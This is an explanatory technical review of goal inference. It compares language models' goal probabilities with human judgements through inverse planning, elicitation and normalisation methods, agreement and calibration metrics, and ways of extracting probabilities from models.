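# Comparing language models' goal probabilities with human judgements: elicitation, calibration and sensitivity to prompt and representation

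## What is goal inference, and how is it computed?

Goal inference is judging which goal an agent is pursuing from its actions and situation. People often do this without noticing. Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, give the example of a friend who gets up from the couch and walks to the kitchen. The friend may want a snack or may be about to make tea; if the friend opens the fridge, a snack becomes the better guess. Psychologists count this ability as part of theory of mind, which Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, describe as the ability to reason about the mental states of others. Mental states include goals, beliefs, desires and perceptions, and an observer often has to infer several of them together.

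An observer can be more or less confident in these guesses. Someone watching the friend might put the probability of the snack at 80%. To study such judgements, researchers usually list candidate goals, and the observer divides the probability among them. The probability of each goal before the agent does anything is the prior, and its probability once the observer has taken the actions into account is the posterior. Many experiments use three candidates, but the list can be far longer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues had people guess which English word somebody was spelling with lettered blocks, and the blocks allowed between 145 and 807 words, depending on the scene.

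Researchers can put the same scene and the same candidates to a language model, and compare its probabilities with the ones people give.

### Language models in brief

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a computational system that predicts the next word from the words before it. The model does this by assigning a probability to every possible next word. In the book's illustration, the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33 after "So long and thanks for". Strictly, the model predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) notes that a common method splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness".

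The prompt is the text that a user supplies. To produce an answer, the software picks a next token at random according to the next-token probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text. Sampling temperature controls how random this choice is. The University of Washington's *Large Language Models* lecture describes it as controlling the entropy of the next-token probabilities, which is roughly how widely they spread. These are all probabilities of pieces of text, and further work is needed to get a probability for each goal from them.

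### Inverse planning

Inverse planning is the standard way to compute what an observer should conclude about an agent's goal. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) sets out the method and tests it against human judgements. The method reverses ordinary planning, which starts with a goal and finds actions that would achieve it. For each candidate goal, inverse planning calculates how likely the observed actions would be if the agent were planning for that goal, and it favours the goals that make those actions likely. This relies on a principle of rationality, the expectation that agents tend to take efficient routes to what they want.

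Bayes' rule turns this into arithmetic:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(goal) × P(action 1 | goal) × P(action 2 | goal) × …

The vertical bar means "given", and ∝ means "is proportional to". For each candidate goal, the likelihood is the product of the probabilities of the agent's actions, each judged from the agent's position at the time. We multiply this likelihood by the goal's prior, then divide the result by the total over all the goals so that the posteriors add up to 1.

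The action probabilities have to come from a model of the agent. The usual choice is a Boltzmann-rational agent, which takes good actions more often than bad ones without being perfect:

P(action | goal) = exp(β × Q(action)) ÷ the sum of exp(β × Q) over all available actions

Here Q is minus the cost of reaching the goal if the agent begins with that action, so a shorter route means a higher Q. The parameter β governs how reliably the agent picks the best action. At β = 0 it moves at random, and as β grows it makes fewer mistakes, until it always takes a shortest route. Baker and colleagues call β the level of determinism in the agent's actions.

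Some authors also call β the "inverse temperature", which is easy to confuse with sampling temperature because the formulas have the same form. β is an assumption about how efficiently the observed person acts. Changing the sampling temperature affects how the language model picks its words, but does not change this assumption.

### A worked example

Ying, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)*, wrote short game-show scenes in which a contestant heads for one of three trophies. In one scene, the gold trophy is 2 steps east of Alice, the silver is 3 steps south and the bronze is 5 steps south. Alice walks 4 steps south, and the task is to infer which trophy she is after.

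Suppose she can move north, south, east or west, each move carries a penalty of 1, β = 1, and the three trophies are equally likely to be her goal at the start. For now, we ignore the action of picking up a trophy.

If Alice wants bronze, her total route is 5 steps when she starts south. Any other first move takes her a step further away and makes the route 7 steps. The probability of going south is therefore exp(−5) ÷ (exp(−5) + 3 × exp(−7)), which is 0.711. This probability is the same at each later step, because one move always brings her closer and the other three each add two steps to the route. The likelihood of four steps south is therefore 0.711⁴, or 0.256.

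If Alice wants silver, the first three steps still have a probability of 0.711 each. But they put her on the silver trophy, so every move now takes her one step away from it. All four moves are therefore equally likely, and going south has a probability of 0.25. The likelihood of the four steps together drops to 0.090.

The moves are much less likely if the goal is gold. The best first move would be east, and south has a probability of only 0.096. After that, north and east both lie on a shortest route back to gold, so the probability of south falls to 0.060 for each of the three remaining steps. Multiplying the four probabilities gives a likelihood of about 0.00002.

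| Goal | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Likelihood | Posterior, equal priors | Posterior, prior ∝ 1/distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 0.096 | 0.060 | 0.060 | 0.060 | 0.00002 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Silver | 0.711 | 0.711 | 0.711 | 0.250 | 0.090 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Bronze | 0.711 | 0.711 | 0.711 | 0.711 | 0.256 | 0.74 | 0.63 |

With equal priors, bronze has a posterior probability of 0.256 ÷ (0.256 + 0.090 + 0.00002), or 0.74. Only the fourth step, where Alice walks past the silver trophy, gives evidence about whether her goal is bronze or silver.

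The last column uses the prior that Ying and colleagues chose for their system, reasoning that agents are more likely to go for things that are close. Each trophy's prior is proportional to 1 divided by its distance, which gives weights of 1/2 for gold, 1/3 for silver and 1/5 for bronze. Alice's steps are the same, but the probability of bronze falls to 0.63.

The result also depends on β. With equal priors, the probability that Alice wants bronze is 0.65 at β = 0.5 and 0.79 at β = 2. It can't exceed 0.80, however efficient she is, because an Alice who wants silver and has already reached it must still move, and she moves south one time in four. This limit arises because the model leaves out the pick-up action. If Alice can pick up the trophy she is standing on, at a cost of 1, and the game ends when she does, an Alice who wants silver will usually take it. Walking on is then much stronger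 evidence against silver, and the probability of bronze at β = 1 rises to 0.89.

So 0.63, 0.74 and 0.89 are all correct answers to slightly different versions of the problem. The exact number depends on the prior, on β and on which actions the modeller lets Alice take, but the ranking is fairly stable here, since bronze comes first in each version. People in the experiment also chose bronze, while the two language models tested favoured silver.

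### Where the prior and β come from

Bayes' rule does not specify the prior or β, so researchers have chosen them in different ways. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues based the prior in their word-guessing task on how common each word is in English. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) gave every goal the same prior probability. Researchers usually choose β by trying a range of values and keeping the one whose results best match human ratings.

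That method goes back to the 2009 study. In its first experiment, 16 people watched animations of a figure moving through a simple maze towards one of three marked goals. The animation paused partway, and each person picked the most likely goal and rated the others relative to it. Baker and colleagues rescaled the ratings to add up to 1 to compare them with posteriors. A model with one fixed goal per figure correlated with the human ratings at 0.82 (1 would be a perfect linear match), and fitted best at β = 0.5. A model in which the figure could change goals along the way correlated at 0.97, with β = 2.0.

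The two values of β differ even though the people and the animations were the same. A model that doesn't allow the agent to change goals has to treat every detour as an error, so it must assume an agent who makes more errors. A fitted β therefore depends partly on what the rest of the model leaves out, and is not a direct measure of how rational people think others are.

The high correlation should also be interpreted with care, because a crude rule that looks only at the figure's latest move scored 0.96 in the same experiment. It scored so high because the two methods agree in most of the animations. They differ when the earlier path matters. In some scenes, the figure walked around a wall that had a gap in it, which made sense for goal A but was a wasteful way to reach B. At a point where the latest moves fitted both goals equally, people still rated A nearly twice as likely as B. Inverse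 planning reproduced that judgement, but the latest-move rule did not.

The formula so far assumes that the agent knows where everything is. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) drops that assumption. In one scene, a student leaves an office to buy lunch from a food truck. He can see the Korean truck, but walks past it and around a building to check a second parking space. He finds the Lebanese truck there and goes back to the Korean one. Observers concluded that he had wanted Mexican food most and had probably expected to find the Mexican truck, which was nowhere in the scene.

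The 2017 model assumes that the student acts on beliefs he updates from what he can see, and it computes a joint posterior over his beliefs and desires. Over 73 scenes, its inferences correlated with human ratings at 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. For a simpler version, which assumes the student always knows the true state of the world, the correlations were 0.72 for desires and roughly zero for beliefs. Baker and colleagues again fitted β to the human ratings, so some of the match comes from tuning, although a single parameter could hardly produce the whole pattern.

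This is why researchers mainly judge language models against human ratings. Ying and colleagues argue that probabilistic social reasoning has no "ground-truth" answer, and they score models by how closely the models' ratings follow people's. Alice does have a goal, but if it turns out to be silver, that one outcome does not make a probability of 0.74 for bronze a bad judgement.

### Why false-belief tests are not enough

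Much of the debate about theory of mind in language models has focused on a different kind of test, the false-belief task. In the Sally-Anne version, as Hu and colleagues describe it, Sally leaves a sandwich on the table and goes out of the room, and Anne moves it under the couch. The test asks where Sally will look when she comes back. The correct answer is the table, because Sally did not see the move and still believes the sandwich is there. Developmental psychologists designed such tasks to find out when children begin to understand that other people can be wrong.

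Language models now solve classic theory-of-mind tasks. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, studied how models do this, mainly using one open model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They found a group of internal components that track whether a representation differs from the current state of the world. The same signal appears for an out-of-date photograph, which doesn't involve anyone's mind. Some of the success therefore comes from a general mechanism, though the study doesn't rule out further processes specific to beliefs.

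Scoring poses a more basic problem for goal probabilities. A test with one correct answer records only which option a model ranked first. Suppose three models infer Alice's goal from her walk. The first gives bronze 0.74 and silver 0.26, the second gives bronze 0.99, and the third gives bronze 0.40, silver 0.35 and gold 0.25. All three pass, although the second expresses almost no uncertainty and the third barely accounts for Alice walking away from the gold. Sally's story is even less suitable for this purpose because its facts are meant to leave no room for doubt, so there is little human uncertainty for a model to match.

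In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) distinguish human-level from human-like systems, which scores based on a single correct label per item conflate. A human-level system gets as many answers right as people do, while a human-like one also reproduces their uncertainty, disagreements and errors. To find out what single labels leave out, they took 30 items from each of nine existing benchmarks and had 117 people answer on sliders from 0 to 100 and rate their confidence separately. Many answers fell in the middle of the scale, and people were often highly confident in them, so a middling answer did not simply mean confusion. On average, people's answers agreed with the official label 69.7% of the time. Only two of the nine benchmarks concern theory of mind (the rest cover topics such as irony, dark humour and moral judgement), so this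 figure is evidence against single labels in general more than against false-belief tests.

Comparing whole sets of probabilities is a stricter test, but it still only tests behaviour. Hu and colleagues distinguish a model that gives the same answers as people from one that reaches them by the same computation. They imagine an engineer who hears that animals pass a self-recognition test by touching a red dot on their own forehead when they see it in a mirror. The engineer builds a robot that raises its arm to its forehead whenever a red dot comes into view. The robot passes the test, but this doesn't show that it recognises itself. Similarly, a language model could give bronze a probability of 0.74 without working out anything about Alice's route.

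## How are human judgements collected, and what counts as agreement with them?

The simplest way to collect human judgements is to ask people to rate how likely each candidate goal seems. In the gameshow experiment, Ying and colleagues asked how likely it was that Alice was trying to reach each trophy, on a scale from 1 ("Definitely not this trophy") to 7 ("Definitely this trophy"). They recruited 46 people, and 14 to 16 of them rated each scene.

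Such ratings are easy to give, but they aren't probabilities. The label for 4 was "Equally likely or unlikely". Someone with no idea which trophy Alice wants could reasonably choose 4 for all three, which would add up to 150% if 4 means a 50% chance.

Sliders allow finer answers. In a later experiment by Ying and colleagues, people watched animations of a player collecting keys in a maze to reach one of four gems. They rated each gem on a slider from 0 ("Extremely Unlikely") to 100 ("Extremely Likely"). The researchers then normalised the ratings, dividing each person's four numbers by their total so that they added up to 1. Normalisation discards the overall level of the answers, so four sliders at 90 and four at 10 both become a probability of 0.25 for each gem.

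Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026) did not normalise people's ratings in *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*. They studied everyday inferences, such as how likely it is that traffic was worse than usual after an accident on the highway, rather than goals. People judged one statement at a time, so their answers did not have to add up to 1. Many researchers would still have rescaled each person's ratings to a common average and spread, because people use scales differently. Kamath and colleagues kept the raw numbers, reasoning that someone who never goes above 95 may mean exactly that. To make the numbers comparable, they gave everyone a guide to the scale and five practice examples, with feedback, before they began.

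A checkbox is quicker than a slider, which helps when people have to answer repeatedly during one animation. Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind*, used a version of the maze with keys hidden in boxes and asked people to tick every gem that was likely to be the player's goal. However, people can't show that they think one ticked gem is likelier than another. The result also depends on what they count as "likely". Suppose everyone in a group believes that three goals have probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. The group appears certain if they all tick only the top goal, but evenly split between two goals if they all tick anything above 0.25.

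Payment can affect that threshold. To encourage calibrated answers, Ying and colleagues gave participants 1/N bonus points if they ticked N gems including the right one, and nothing if they missed it. The expected bonus is therefore the average probability of the ticked gems. For someone with the probabilities above, it is 0.60 points for ticking one gem, 0.45 for two and 0.33 for all three. A participant who wanted only to maximise the expected bonus would tick just the most likely gem. The rule discourages ticking every gem, but it doesn't reward participants for showing their uncertainty.

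### Block Words: goals that nobody lists

All these formats show people the candidate goals, and a list can suggest a goal they would not have thought of. The Block Words experiment by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues avoids this. Participants watched an animation of somebody stacking lettered blocks into a tower and guessed the word, which could be any English word of 3 to 8 letters that the blocks could spell. At each pause, they could type in as many guesses as they liked and withdraw earlier ones. Each of a person's n current guesses counted as a probability of 1/n. A correct word earned 10 cents divided by n, the same payment rule as for the checkboxes.

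The experiment had 100 participants and 16 scenarios. Each person saw eight, so 50 people saw each scenario. In some scenarios, the blocks went up in an obvious order, and completing the visible letters was a good way to guess the word. In others, the obvious completion was irrational. For example, if somebody puts "i" on top of "n" and "k", "pink" comes to mind, but if they then put "t" on top of "p", "pink" makes little sense, because they would have to take the "t" off again. In garden-path scenarios, the opening moves suggested a word but were made only to reach other blocks. Other scenarios used uncommon words such as "chump" and "banish".

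Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared the guesses with three computer models. One did exact inverse planning over every possible word. Another only completed partial words, without evaluating whether the moves made sense. The third proposed a handful of completions, then used inverse planning to drop the implausible ones. This combined model came closest to people when it kept only two samples at a time. Its similarity to the human guesses, measured by intersection over union (explained below; 1 is a perfect match), was 0.35, against 0.31 for exact inference and 0.30 to 0.32 for completion alone. These gaps are small, and the researchers had tuned the models to the same human data. The scenarios with irrational completions provide better evidence. In those, people found the right word considerably more often than the completion-only model did, so they must have been taking the efficiency of the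 moves into account.

### Turning ratings into probabilities

Suppose someone rates three trophies 6, 6 and 1 on the seven-point scale. Dividing each rating by the sum gives 0.46, 0.46 and 0.08. But a rating of 1 means "definitely not", so we could instead subtract 1 from each rating before dividing, which gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0.

The choice matters most for confident answers. A person who is sure of the gold trophy will rate the three goals 7, 1 and 1. Dividing by the sum turns these ratings into 0.78, 0.11 and 0.11, and 0.78 is the highest probability anyone can express with three goals. People who are certain will then look hesitant, and a model that assigns 0.95 will look overconfident by comparison. Subtracting 1 from each rating before dividing removes this problem, and the wording of the scale supports doing so. This method still assumes that the step from "very unlikely" to "somewhat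 unlikely" is as large as any other step, which need not be true.

The order in which we normalise and average the answers also affects the result. Suppose one person sets three sliders to 100, 0 and 0, and another sets them to 20, 20 and 0. If we normalise each person's answers before averaging them, we get 0.75, 0.25 and 0. If we average first, we get 0.86, 0.14 and 0, because the person who used bigger numbers counts for more.

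In the gameshow study, Ying and colleagues correlated the model's probabilities with the average raw ratings, without converting the ratings first. Subtracting 1 from every rating wouldn't have affected that correlation, but dividing each scene's ratings by their sum would have, because the sums differ from scene to scene. Correlations with raw and normalised ratings are therefore not quite the same quantity, even when they come from the same answers.

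### Exclusions and averages

Researchers also decide whose answers to keep. In the gameshow study, Ying and colleagues excluded six people who disagreed with the majority about the most likely trophy in at least five of their seven scenes. This rule may remove people who weren't paying attention, but it would also remove anyone who sincerely read the scenes in an unusual way. The people left will always agree with each other more than the original group did, which makes the human average look more reliable than it was.

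Other exclusions raise milder versions of the same problem. For the gem mazes, Ying and colleagues dropped 13 people who gave every option a high score, who may have been careless or may have meant that it could be any of them. In Block Words, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues excluded 36 of the 800 responses because the person never changed their guesses and another 139 because the person added guesses without ever removing any, together more than a fifth of the data. Excluding these people was reasonable because they had misunderstood the instructions, but it left only participants who revised their guesses, as inverse planning predicts people will.

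Kamath and colleagues used a safer rule. They mixed five attention checks in with the real questions and excluded anyone who failed more than one. Since the rule doesn't depend on the answers to the real questions, it can't directly select for agreement.

Averaging the remaining answers can hide disagreement between participants. If half of them are sure that Alice wants silver and half are sure that she wants bronze, the average is 0.5 for each, the same as if every participant thought the two equally likely. In their paper on benchmarking, Ying and colleagues use the example of "The Dress", a photograph of a dress whose colours people see differently. The average judgement looks very uncertain, although each viewer is sure. In their own data on irony and fantasy stories, answers to some items also clustered at both ends of the scale, and participants reported high confidence.

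Kamath and colleagues tested each of their 210 items for more than one cluster of answers and found no significant case, although 25 to 30 answers per item is not many for detecting a second cluster. They also found that people never closely agreed on a medium likelihood. The items with middling averages had the widest spread of answers, so for those items an average of 50 poorly describes what most individuals said.

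People may disagree because the scene leaves the answer open or because they read a badly worded question in different ways, a distinction that Ying and colleagues draw. We would want a model to reproduce only the first kind of disagreement. We can't distinguish the two from an average, so it helps to publish the individual answers.

### Measuring agreement

Most studies of goal inference report the Pearson correlation, written r. With x for the human values, y for the model's values, and x̄ and ȳ for their averages, it is

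r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) ÷ √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

The correlation r is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, 0 if there is no linear relationship, and −1 if they lie exactly on a falling line. Some papers report its square, R², which is smaller than r for any positive correlation below 1. For example, an R² of 0.59 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.77.

Correlation is high whenever a model's probabilities rise roughly in a straight line with the human ones, even if the values themselves are far apart. Suppose people on average give three goals probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. An overconfident model gives 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, and a hedging model gives 0.40, 0.34 and 0.26. The two models' probabilities are very different, but their correlations with the human values are 0.94 and 0.98, and either would look excellent in a paper. A model that moved each human value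 exactly halfway towards one third would have a correlation of 1.

Total variation compares the probabilities themselves. It is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV = ½ Σ |P(goal) − Q(goal)|

Here P is the human distribution and Q the model's. The result is the amount of probability we would have to move between goals to turn one distribution into the other. It is 0.30 for the overconfident model and 0.20 for the hedging one.

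Intersection over union uses the same information as total variation (TV). It is the sum, over all goals, of the smaller of the two probabilities, divided by the sum of the larger ones. For two distributions that each add up to 1, this equals (1 − TV) ÷ (1 + TV), so on a single scene it always ranks models in the same order as total variation. The score is lower than the share of probability the distributions have in common, though. Two distributions that share 61% of their probability score only 0.44.

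Jensen–Shannon divergence is a third option, and comes from information theory. It starts from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(P, M) = Σ P(goal) × log₂(P(goal) ÷ M(goal)), which measures how badly M serves as a substitute for P. That quantity becomes infinite if M gives zero to a goal that P considers possible. The Jensen–Shannon version avoids this by comparing both distributions with their midpoint, M = ½(P + Q):

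JSD = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M)

With logarithms to base 2, it runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common.

| Compared with human (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) | Overconfident model (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) | Hedging model (0.40, 0.34, 0.26) | Perfect match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.94 | 0.98 | 1 |
| Total variation | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Intersection over union | 0.54 | 0.67 | 1 |
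| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0 |

The hedging model does better on all four measures here, but the correlations barely show that both models are far from the human judgements. None of the four measures shows whether a model is overconfident or hedging, so we have to look at the probabilities to find out.

Researchers usually pool the points from many scenes before computing a correlation, so the result depends on the choice of scenes and goals. Block Words is an extreme case because people and models both give zero probability to nearly all of the hundreds of possible words. Suppose a person and a model each name four words, two of them the same. Over the six words that either of them named, the correlation is −0.5. Adding 494 words that neither named raises it to +0.5, although the guesses are the same. Intersection over union is one third in both cases, which is why Zhi-Xuan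 and colleagues used it to fit their models. They also computed the correlation, the overlap and the total variation, and the combined model performed best on each.

The distributions compared so far are over goals, but we can also compare how people's ratings of a single goal are distributed with how a model's are. Wasserstein distance, also called earth mover's distance, suits this comparison because it accounts for how far apart ratings are on the scale. For example, a model rating of 50 is closer to a human rating of 55 than a model rating of 90 is. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance we would have to shift the ratings in one set to turn it into the other. If half of the people answer 20 and half answer 80, while the model's answer is always 50, the averages are identical but the Wasserstein distance is 30 points. Total variation or Jensen–Shannon divergence makes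 more sense for goals such as gold, silver and bronze, which have no such order.

*CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) follows this division. It tests 50 language models, released between April 2024 and April 2026, on 258 common-sense reasoning experiments from 100 published papers. It reports R² for average answers. To compare distributions of answers, it uses earth mover's distance for slider ratings and Jensen–Shannon divergence for choices between categories. Whether repeated answers from one model can fairly be compared with answers from many people depends partly on sampling temperature.

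### The true goal and the ideal observer

We might compare a model's probabilities with the average human judgement, the agent's actual goal, or the posterior of an ideal observer who considers every candidate goal and applies Bayes' rule without error.

Human judgements, exact inverse planning and the true goal can disagree, as in a Block Words scenario where the goal was "chump". Zhi-Xuan and colleagues arranged the moves so that more common words such as "jump" and "hump" seemed likely. Most people did not think of "chump" until the last step, but exact inverse planning gave it a sizeable probability two steps earlier, despite its low prior as a rare word. At that point the average human judgement favoured the wrong words and exact inverse planning treated "chump" as one of several good possibilities, so a model could not match both of them and the true goal.

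Comparing probabilities with true goals calls for other measures. The Brier score is the sum of the squared differences between the stated probabilities and what happened:

Brier = Σ (P(goal) − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for the true goal and 0 for the rest, so the Brier score runs from 0 for a fully confident correct answer to 2 for a fully confident wrong one. With two options, some authors report half this score. The log score is −ln P(true goal). Lower is again better, but there is no upper limit, and a model that gives the true goal zero probability gets an infinite score.

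One scene is too little to judge a model by. If the first goal is true, the overconfident model from the table has a Brier score of 0.02 and the hedging model has 0.54. If the second goal is true, the scores are 1.66 and 0.66. Over many scenes like this one, in which the three goals are true 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, an observer who always gives 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 has an average Brier score of 0.54, compared with 0.61 for the hedging model and 0.68 for the overconfident one. The average log scores, in the same order, are 0.90, 1.01 and 1.21. On both measures, stating the correct probabilities gives the lowest, and so best, possible average score. Statisticians call scores with this property proper. Paying participants according to either score would reward them for reporting their uncertainty honestly, which the 1/N bonus does not do.

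Calibration looks at just one aspect of this. Of all the occasions on which a model gives its favourite goal a probability of about 0.9, that goal should be the true one about 90% of the time. Expected calibration error sorts the model's answers into bins according to this top probability, takes the gap in each bin between the average stated probability and the share of correct answers, and averages the gaps:

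ECE = Σ (share of answers in the bin) × |share correct − average stated probability|

Suppose a model answers 100 scenes. In 60 of them it gives its answer a probability of 0.9, and 42 of those answers (70%) are right. In the other 40 it gives a probability of 0.6, and 24 (60%) are right. The gaps between probability and accuracy are 0.2 and 0. Weighting each gap by its share of the scenes gives an expected calibration error of 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12.

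A model can have a low calibration error without using the actions at all. If each of three goals is the true one equally often, a model that always gives each goal a probability of one third is perfectly calibrated, but its answers don't help identify the goal. Calibration error also changes with the number of bins and can be quite unstable for a few dozen scenes, the size of most goal-inference experiments, so it is best to report it alongside a Brier or log score.

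A more awkward problem with true goals in these experiments is that the designers choose them. Garden-path scenarios are meant to mislead, so an observer whose probabilities work well in ordinary life will seem overconfident on a set that contains many of them. The same observer could seem well calibrated on a different mix of scenarios. The human average for a single scene doesn't depend on the mix, which is one practical reason to compare models with people.

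### How high could agreement go?

Even a perfect model of the average person would not correlate at 1 with the average ratings of 20 people, because another 20 people would give slightly different averages. Researchers usually estimate this noise by splitting the participants at random into two halves, averaging the ratings within each half, and correlating the two sets of averages. They repeat this with many random splits and take the mean, which is called the split-half correlation.

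It understates how reliable the full sample is, since each half contains only half the people. The Spearman–Brown correction makes up for this:

full-sample reliability = 2r ÷ (1 + r)

With a split-half correlation of 0.78, we should expect the whole group's averages to correlate at about 0.88 (1.56 ÷ 1.78) with those of a second group of the same size.

If a model predicted the whole population's averages exactly, it would add no sampling noise of its own, as a second group of people would. The only noise would be in the human sample, so the expected correlation would be the square root of the reliability, which is 0.94 for a reliability of 0.88. This is the noise ceiling in the strict sense, the highest agreement a model could be expected to reach. The same data can therefore give a "ceiling" of 0.78, 0.88 or 0.94, depending on the method.

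| Split-half correlation | Full-sample reliability | Expected correlation for a perfect model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.94 |

In the gem-maze study, Ying and colleagues reported split-half correlations between 0.73 and 0.80 as the noise ceiling, apparently without the correction. This helps explain why, in one version of the game, OpenAI's o3 model correlated with people at 0.81, above the reported ceiling of 0.73. The expected limit for that version is nearer 0.92, which o3 did not reach.

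Wu and colleagues did apply the correction, averaging over 100 random splits. For the text experiments, the human reference was an R² of 0.93, and the best language model reached 0.59. They could calculate the reference only for the 179 of 258 experiments that had individual answers and at least ten answers per judgement, but the gap is far too large for noise in the human ratings to explain.

Splitting one group in two captures only the noise from who happened to take part. Rerunning an experiment also changes the date, the pool of recruits and often the web page. When Wu and colleagues reran 15 of their experiments with 521 new participants, the new averages matched the originals with an R² of 0.84, compared with 0.62 for responses from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The 15 experiments are a different set from the ones behind the 0.93, so we can't subtract one figure from the other, but 0.84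 is probably a more realistic estimate of how closely a new group of people would match the original group. Agreement can be higher with careful procedures. When Kamath and colleagues had new people rate 30 of their items, the rank correlation between the old and new averages was 0.98, and it barely changed when they reworded the question.

The Spearman–Brown formula applies to correlations and has no direct equivalent for intersection over union, so the score of 0.44 between two halves of the Block Words participants is uncorrected. The best model's 0.35 may therefore be further below the real limit than the gap between the two scores.

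### Should people be the standard?

In their benchmarking paper, Ying and colleagues argue that anyone who calls a system human-like has to compare it with human data. People's mistakes matter too, because they give clues about how people reach their judgements. There is also a practical reason for the comparison, which is that a machine that works with people needs to anticipate what they will conclude from somebody's behaviour, including when they will be wrong. People also find it easier to predict a machine that reasons in ways they recognise.

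The case against using human judgements as the standard is that people make mistakes. They have limited time and memory, and some of their errors are systematic. Ying and colleagues accept that copying human errors can be counterproductive in tasks with a correct answer, such as proving theorems, and they say there is "no clear answer" on whether AI systems should share human cognitive limitations in general. Critics also commonly object that people's stated confidence is badly calibrated. Ying and colleagues reply that a model of human judgement should include the miscalibration. This is persuasive if the aim is to model people, but much less so if it is to find out what the agent wants.

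Agreement also depends on which people set the standard. Both studies used paid online volunteers. The gameshow participants were native English speakers from the United States and Britain, and the Block Words participants were all in the United States. People from elsewhere might have different expectations about how directly a person walks towards a goal, or which words are common, so these studies don't establish agreement with people in general.

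In goal inference, the agent has a goal, but its actions usually aren't enough to determine what it is. An ideal observer's answer depends on the prior and rationality parameter that the researcher chose. Using human ratings as the standard avoids those choices, but low agreement is ambiguous, since a model might disagree with people because it reasons worse or better than they do.

Wu and colleagues considered whether the second explanation could account for the low agreement they found. In the 11 experiments that reported accuracy, people were right 79% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 73%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model agreed with people more in experiments where its accuracy was higher relative to theirs, with a correlation of 0.72. If superior reasoning caused the disagreement, the correlation should have been negative. This is decent evidence against that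 explanation for this model, though 11 experiments is few and stronger models have come out since. Wu and colleagues also deliberately chose experiments in which people do nearly as well as possible, so they would have few cases like "chump", where a model has to be slower than it could be to agree with people.

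## How can a probability distribution over goals be obtained from a language model?

Researchers can get goal probabilities by having the model write them as numbers or by calculating them from its next-token probabilities. In the earlier example, Alice has walked four steps south, past the silver trophy and towards the bronze.

### Asking for numbers

The simplest method is to copy the human experiments and ask about one goal at a time. After a description of the scene, the prompt could end:

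> How likely is it that Alice is trying to reach the bronze trophy? Answer with a number from 0 to 100.

Kamath and colleagues collected their models' judgements this way. They gave the models the same guide to the scale that people had seen and asked each model every question 30 times. The method works with any model that can write a number, and it closely resembles what the human participants did.

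The three ratings may not add up to 100, so they need the same rescaling as human ratings. Separate questions may also do little to distinguish the candidates. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) gave open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters answers to factual questions and asked for the probability that each answer was correct. On average, the models gave correct answers a probability only 0.056 higher than plausible wrong ones. Replacing one accepted name for an answer with the standard name had a larger effect, raising the stated probability by 0.114 on a set of trivia questions. Larger models may do better, but a trophy's rating could well depend on whether the prompt calls it "the bronze trophy" or "the third-place cup".

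Asking for all the probabilities at once puts the alternatives side by side:

> Give the probability that Alice is trying to reach each trophy: gold, silver, bronze. The three numbers must add up to 1.

*Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) used this format for planning puzzles with up to about 20 candidate goals on average. The probabilities a model gives sometimes don't sum to 1. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) normalised them when that happened.

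The order of the list can also affect the answer. In the planning puzzles, Gusmão and colleagues saw signs that models neglected candidates in the middle, and OpenAI's GPT-4o tended to favour the first one. The researchers did not shuffle the lists to measure the effect. Asking about each goal separately avoids the problem but loses the direct comparison between goals.

### Reading the probabilities of goal names

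We can also leave a sentence unfinished and look at the model's probabilities for the next token:

> Alice is trying to reach the trophy made of

Suppose "bronze" has a probability of 0.30, "silver" 0.10 and "gold" almost none. Renormalising these to add up to 1 gives 0.75, 0.25 and about 0, but hides the 0.60 that went to other words. Some of those words may refer to the same trophies. For example, after "Alice is trying to reach the", the model might write "farthest", which also means the bronze trophy. If "farthest" has a probability of 0.20, counting it as bronze gives bronze 0.50 out of 0.60, or 0.83. Reporting the total before renormalisation helps, because a small total means that the listed names cover little of what the model would write.

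Names made of several tokens cause a different problem. Suppose "apple" is one token with a probability of 0.20, and "condiment bottle" is three tokens with probabilities of 0.20, 0.90 and 0.90. The probability of "condiment bottle" is the product of the three, 0.162, so the apple's share after renormalisation is 0.55. Kim and Kang instead score each name by the geometric mean of its token probabilities, so that long answers aren't penalised for their length. This score is useful, but it is not the probability of a name with several tokens. In this example, the condiment bottle scores 0.545, which reduces the apple's share to 0.27.

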